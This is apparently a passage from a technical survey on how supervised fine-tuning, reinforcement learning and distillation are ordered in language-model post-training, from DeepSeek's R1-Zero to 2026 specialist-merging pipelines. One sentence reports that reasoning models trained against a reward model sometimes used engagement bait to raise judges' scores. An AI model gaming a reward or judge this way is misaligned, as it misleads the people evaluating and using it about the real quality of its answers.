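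The final model still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. The demonstrations may have weakened some of its abilities, but so may the language reward, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test. The two models also differed in their training data and in how long they were trained. Guo and colleagues conclude that SFT may limit exploration, but they report no run that applied R1-Zero's training to a model fine-tuned on human reasoning. Their results show that a strong base model can learn to reason about problems with checkable answers without demonstrations, but not that human demonstrations would have made its reasoning worse.

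### The same approach with preferences

R1-Zero's rewards came from programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about preference learning. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran the closest equivalent for open-ended requests. Their objective was

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; (z, y) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big]$$

where $z$ is reasoning that the model writes before its answer $y$. The reward model scores only the answer. The prompts were about 7,500 real user requests from WildChat, and the reward model was a public one, Skywork, trained on preference data. The main runs used GRPO.

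Some runs started from a base model and used a fixed instruction, much like DeepSeek's, to elicit the format. Others started with SFT on answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to 6,000 other prompts. Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so Bhaskar and colleagues prompted it to write a simulated version. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks, WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. WildBench scores can be as low as −100, so the average can be negative.

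| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −28.7 | −20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| SFT only | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| Developer's own instruct version | 10.1 | 23.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the average by 44 points for Llama and 50 for Qwen, and did better than SFT alone. This is much better than what Raghavendra and colleagues got with DPO on base Llama models, perhaps because the model could keep learning from fresh samples. Doing SFT first added another 20 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen.

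The models trained without demonstrations also beat the instruct versions from Meta and Alibaba, but mainly because they reasoned before answering. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training without the reasoning step, Llama scored 9.8 and Qwen 23.5, about level with the instruct versions. This is still impressive because Meta's instruct model had learned from more than 25 million examples. But Meta's model was better at other things, averaging 30.8 over seven benchmarks that also covered creative writing, instruction following and knowledge, compared with 28.7 for the Llama model trained without SFT.

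The benefit of SFT depended on the skill. The Llama model scored 49.0 on creative writing without SFT and 80.9 with it, and SFT alone accounted for most of the gain. Qwen scored 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2 either way, but it did better without SFT on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, scoring 71.8 compared with 67.3.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Besides teaching a format, the SFT stage gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama examples of better writing than it could have produced, because the answers came from a much stronger model. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1-mini as the teacher and got 36.7 instead of 35.4, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini in particular, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a capable teacher. A cleaner test would follow DeepSeek and take the demonstrations from the model that had learned without any. If those worked almost as well, most of the 20-point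 gap would come from the format; otherwise, most would come from the teacher.

Demonstrations may also have influenced training through the reward model. Skywork was built on Llama 3.1 8B, apparently the instruct version, which had already been through SFT. It was also trained on comparisons between answers written mostly by fully trained assistant models. Its scores may therefore have led the base model toward the style of models trained on demonstrations.

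The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the SFT stage. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned Llama model's chat average after reinforcement learning was 35.4 with Skywork, 39.0 with a newer version of Skywork, and 14.8 with ArmoRM, which they consider weaker. The ArmoRM score is slightly below what the base model achieved with Skywork and no SFT. They tried the alternative reward models only after SFT, so it isn't clear whether a model without demonstrations would be more sensitive to a bad reward model.

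Language models judged the responses on all three chat benchmarks, and training against a reward model can teach tricks that raise such judges' scores. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their reasoning models sometimes used engagement bait. Human evaluators preferred the Llama model that reasoned to the one that didn't, but both had been through SFT. None of the seven benchmarks tests refusals of harmful requests, a behavior that SFT largely determined in Gemini.

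The demonstrations in this experiment were good, so it measures only what a developer loses by skipping good demonstrations. The gap might have been smaller or reversed if labelers had written the SFT answers in a minute or two each, as in the study by Ye and colleagues.

### Demonstrations in the pretraining data

A model that skips SFT may still have trained on demonstrations. The web pages used for pretraining contain homework solutions, interviews, help forum threads and, increasingly, chatbot transcripts. Since pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, a page with a question followed by an answer works much like a demonstration, though it is mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

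A template like DeepSeek's takes advantage of this. The base model has learned how conversations between a user and an assistant usually continue, so the template leads it to imitate the part of its pretraining data that resembles SFT data. Reinforcement learning then starts from that behavior.

Guo and colleagues report that they trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text. However, they found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The data also contained a great deal of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, which they think is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

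Developers of some newer base models add such material deliberately. The pretraining corpus of *K2-Horizon* includes 159 gigabytes of instruction-following and SFT-style data, and a 4.5-terabyte mathematics collection that includes solutions and dialogue. The models then go through mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. This dataset includes records of agents performing tasks, already in the chat format of the finished model. Reinforcement learning after this stage therefore starts from a model that has already trained on demonstrations, even if no stage is called SFT.

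Skipping SFT removes any mistakes that labelers would have added, but it leaves those the base model learned from outdated pages or other companies' chatbots. For example, many web pages from before 2018 correctly name Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, and a base model may repeat the name today. Such mistakes may be harder to find than labelers' mistakes, because nobody can check a pretraining corpus the way they could check a few thousand demonstrations.

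#### Results with other base models

If pretraining supplies the missing demonstrations, the success of R1-Zero's approach should depend on the base model, and it does. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and most improved substantially in mathematics. They found that a strict reward for the answer format hampered the weaker models, which couldn't yet follow the format and spent their early training learning it instead of mathematics.

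Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that Qwen2.5 base models answered mathematics questions best without a template. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to answers. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes reconsidered its own steps before any reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero's training probably strengthened that behavior rather than creating it.

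*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a number puzzle. After identical reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and a Llama model of the same size about 30%. The Qwen model already checked its work and backtracked now and then, while the Llama model rarely did. A small amount of SFT on solutions with these habits let Llama catch up, even when the solutions ended in the wrong answer. Further pretraining on text rich in the same habits also worked. Both methods gave Llama the habits it had lacked, which the reward could then reinforce.

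Bhaskar and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since SFT added three times as much for Llama as for Qwen. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, without demonstrations. It averaged 16.3 on the three chat benchmarks, far above its base model's −20.8 and not far below the 18.8 from SFT. Mathematics problems can't have taught it how to plan a meal or write an email. The base model probably had those abilities already, and the training made it follow the prompt and finish its answer properly.

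The approach does worse when the task requires something that was rare in pretraining. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained models to use chemistry software and found that a base model was slow to learn the format for calling a tool. A short SFT stage helped at least as much as the reinforcement learning. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B as a coding agent with reinforcement learning alone, and the model solved only 1% of the problems from SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba had already put Qwen3-8B through SFT, so it lacked only demonstrations of this kind of work. The best result came from reinforcement learning after a moderate amount of SFT.

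### What developers do now

Most developers kept the SFT stage after R1-Zero, but many changed its size or purpose. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a sequence of lightweight SFT, online reinforcement learning and lightweight DPO. Meta kept SFT and DPO light because it had found that they could "over-constrain the model", limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

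Meta used earlier Llama models to label the SFT data by difficulty, then removed more than half of it as too easy. For Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, it removed 95%. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' later results on easy demonstrations. But Meta published no comparison that separates the effect of less SFT from the effects of harder prompts and other changes. Removing easy examples can also leave bad ones in, because hard questions are more likely to have wrong answers.

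#### Small SFT stages

Some recent recipes use SFT only to make reinforcement learning possible. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a system that turns planning and scheduling problems into mathematical models, used just 1,410 verified demonstrations and 25 updates for SFT. Of these demonstrations, 405 came from problems that the base model had never solved. GRPO could not have learned from those problems otherwise, so demonstrations are most useful there.

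*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the software company Cursor's coding model, describes a similar division of labor between training stages. The developers started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on a large amount of code. They then applied a short SFT phase on selected coding tasks, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks the model carried out as an agent.

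*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes "zero-vision SFT", which leaves out demonstrations that involve images. The model sees only text during SFT, then learns from text and images together in reinforcement learning. It has to apply what it learned from text demonstrations to images, with rewards to correct it. This is a narrower experiment than R1-Zero, but it shows that a developer can leave out demonstrations in one area and still use them in others.

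#### Large SFT stages

Other developers still treat SFT as a main source of ability. *Rufus-Air* states that "SFT is not merely a warm-up," and its SFT data covers general chat, science, mathematics, code and two kinds of agent. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from Nvidia, uses a similarly broad mixture and found that the SFT model performed best after about 1.5 passes through the data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on a mixture that includes instructions from stronger models, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning. The company kept this second stage short for lack of time, having used most of its time on the computing cluster for pretraining.

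According to *What Broke & Why*, Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage that fused different abilities, and general reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 keeps the older order of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its developers also released RL-Zero, a separate branch that applies reinforcement learning to the base model, so that researchers can study the process with fully open pretraining data.

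#### Specialists and merging

A larger change in 2026 is that many developers no longer put one model through all the stages. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), they instead train several specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and search, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning. They then combine the specialists in a single model, often through on-policy distillation with several teachers. They do this partly because reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once tends to improve some at the expense of others, and partly because separate teams can work on separate specialists.

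The table shows where SFT comes in several of these pipelines and in two that train a single model throughout.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning and later stages |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | SFT | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks |
| Kimi K2.5 | SFT on text only | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| MiMo Flash v2 | SFT | About six specialists, then on-policy distillation |
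| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT | Over ten specialists and two rounds of on-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT for each specialist | GRPO for each, then on-policy distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Mid-training only | Three specialists, SFT on their solutions, then more reinforcement learning |
| K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) | Mid-training only | Five specialists, merged by combining parameters, then SFT |

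*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the most detail on the distillation step. The loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary on-policy distillation losses for more than ten specialists. This step replaces the mixed reinforcement learning that was the final training stage of DeepSeek's previous model. A fault in one specialist's demonstrations can still reach the final model if the specialist's own reinforcement learning doesn't remove it.

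DeepSeek also cut back on human comparisons. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model now judges answers against written criteria, which replaces a separate reward model that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human annotations. However, a model that judges itself may overlook its own mistakes, as the judge in Ye and colleagues' experiments probably overlooked the demonstrator's.

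The demonstrations that remain often come from models already trained with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-R1's did. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on solutions from its own specialist models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5's output when fine-tuning its Inkling model.

#### SFT at the end

K2-Horizon's largest model comes closest to reversing the original order. Its developers started reinforcement learning straight after mid-training, with a separate specialist for each of five areas. Demonstrations embedded in the earlier stages seem to have taught the model much of what SFT normally would. Before reinforcement learning, the office-work specialist made at least one invalid tool call in 32% of its attempts. These errors almost disappeared within about 30 steps, whereas the chemistry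 agents improved slowly at first.

The developers used rewards to train one specialist model to admit when it didn't know an answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining to answer. On a question that has an answer, guessing therefore gives a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 25%. If the question has no good answer, the reward for declining is 1. This is close to the training that Schulman proposed. On a test of factual recall, the model avoided a wrong answer on 21% of the questions whose answers it didn't know, up from 15%, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The figure rose to 35% when the developers merged the specialists.

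The developers ran SFT last, on 330 billion tokens, to fix weaknesses they had found when testing the merged model, such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent formats. The first 280 billion tokens weren't filtered for correctness, but the last 50 billion included only correct solutions. Because reinforcement learning comes before SFT in this order, SFT can't narrow the range of answers available to it. But no later reinforcement learning can correct the demonstrations' mistakes.

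K2-Horizon's developers added a brief preference stage for the versions with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters because, after long training on extended tasks, these models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly. They collected examples of the loops from the models' own output, turned them into preference pairs and trained on those. This removed nearly all of the loops and left standard benchmark scores unchanged. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, had no SFT stage and instead learned from specialists through on-policy distillation.
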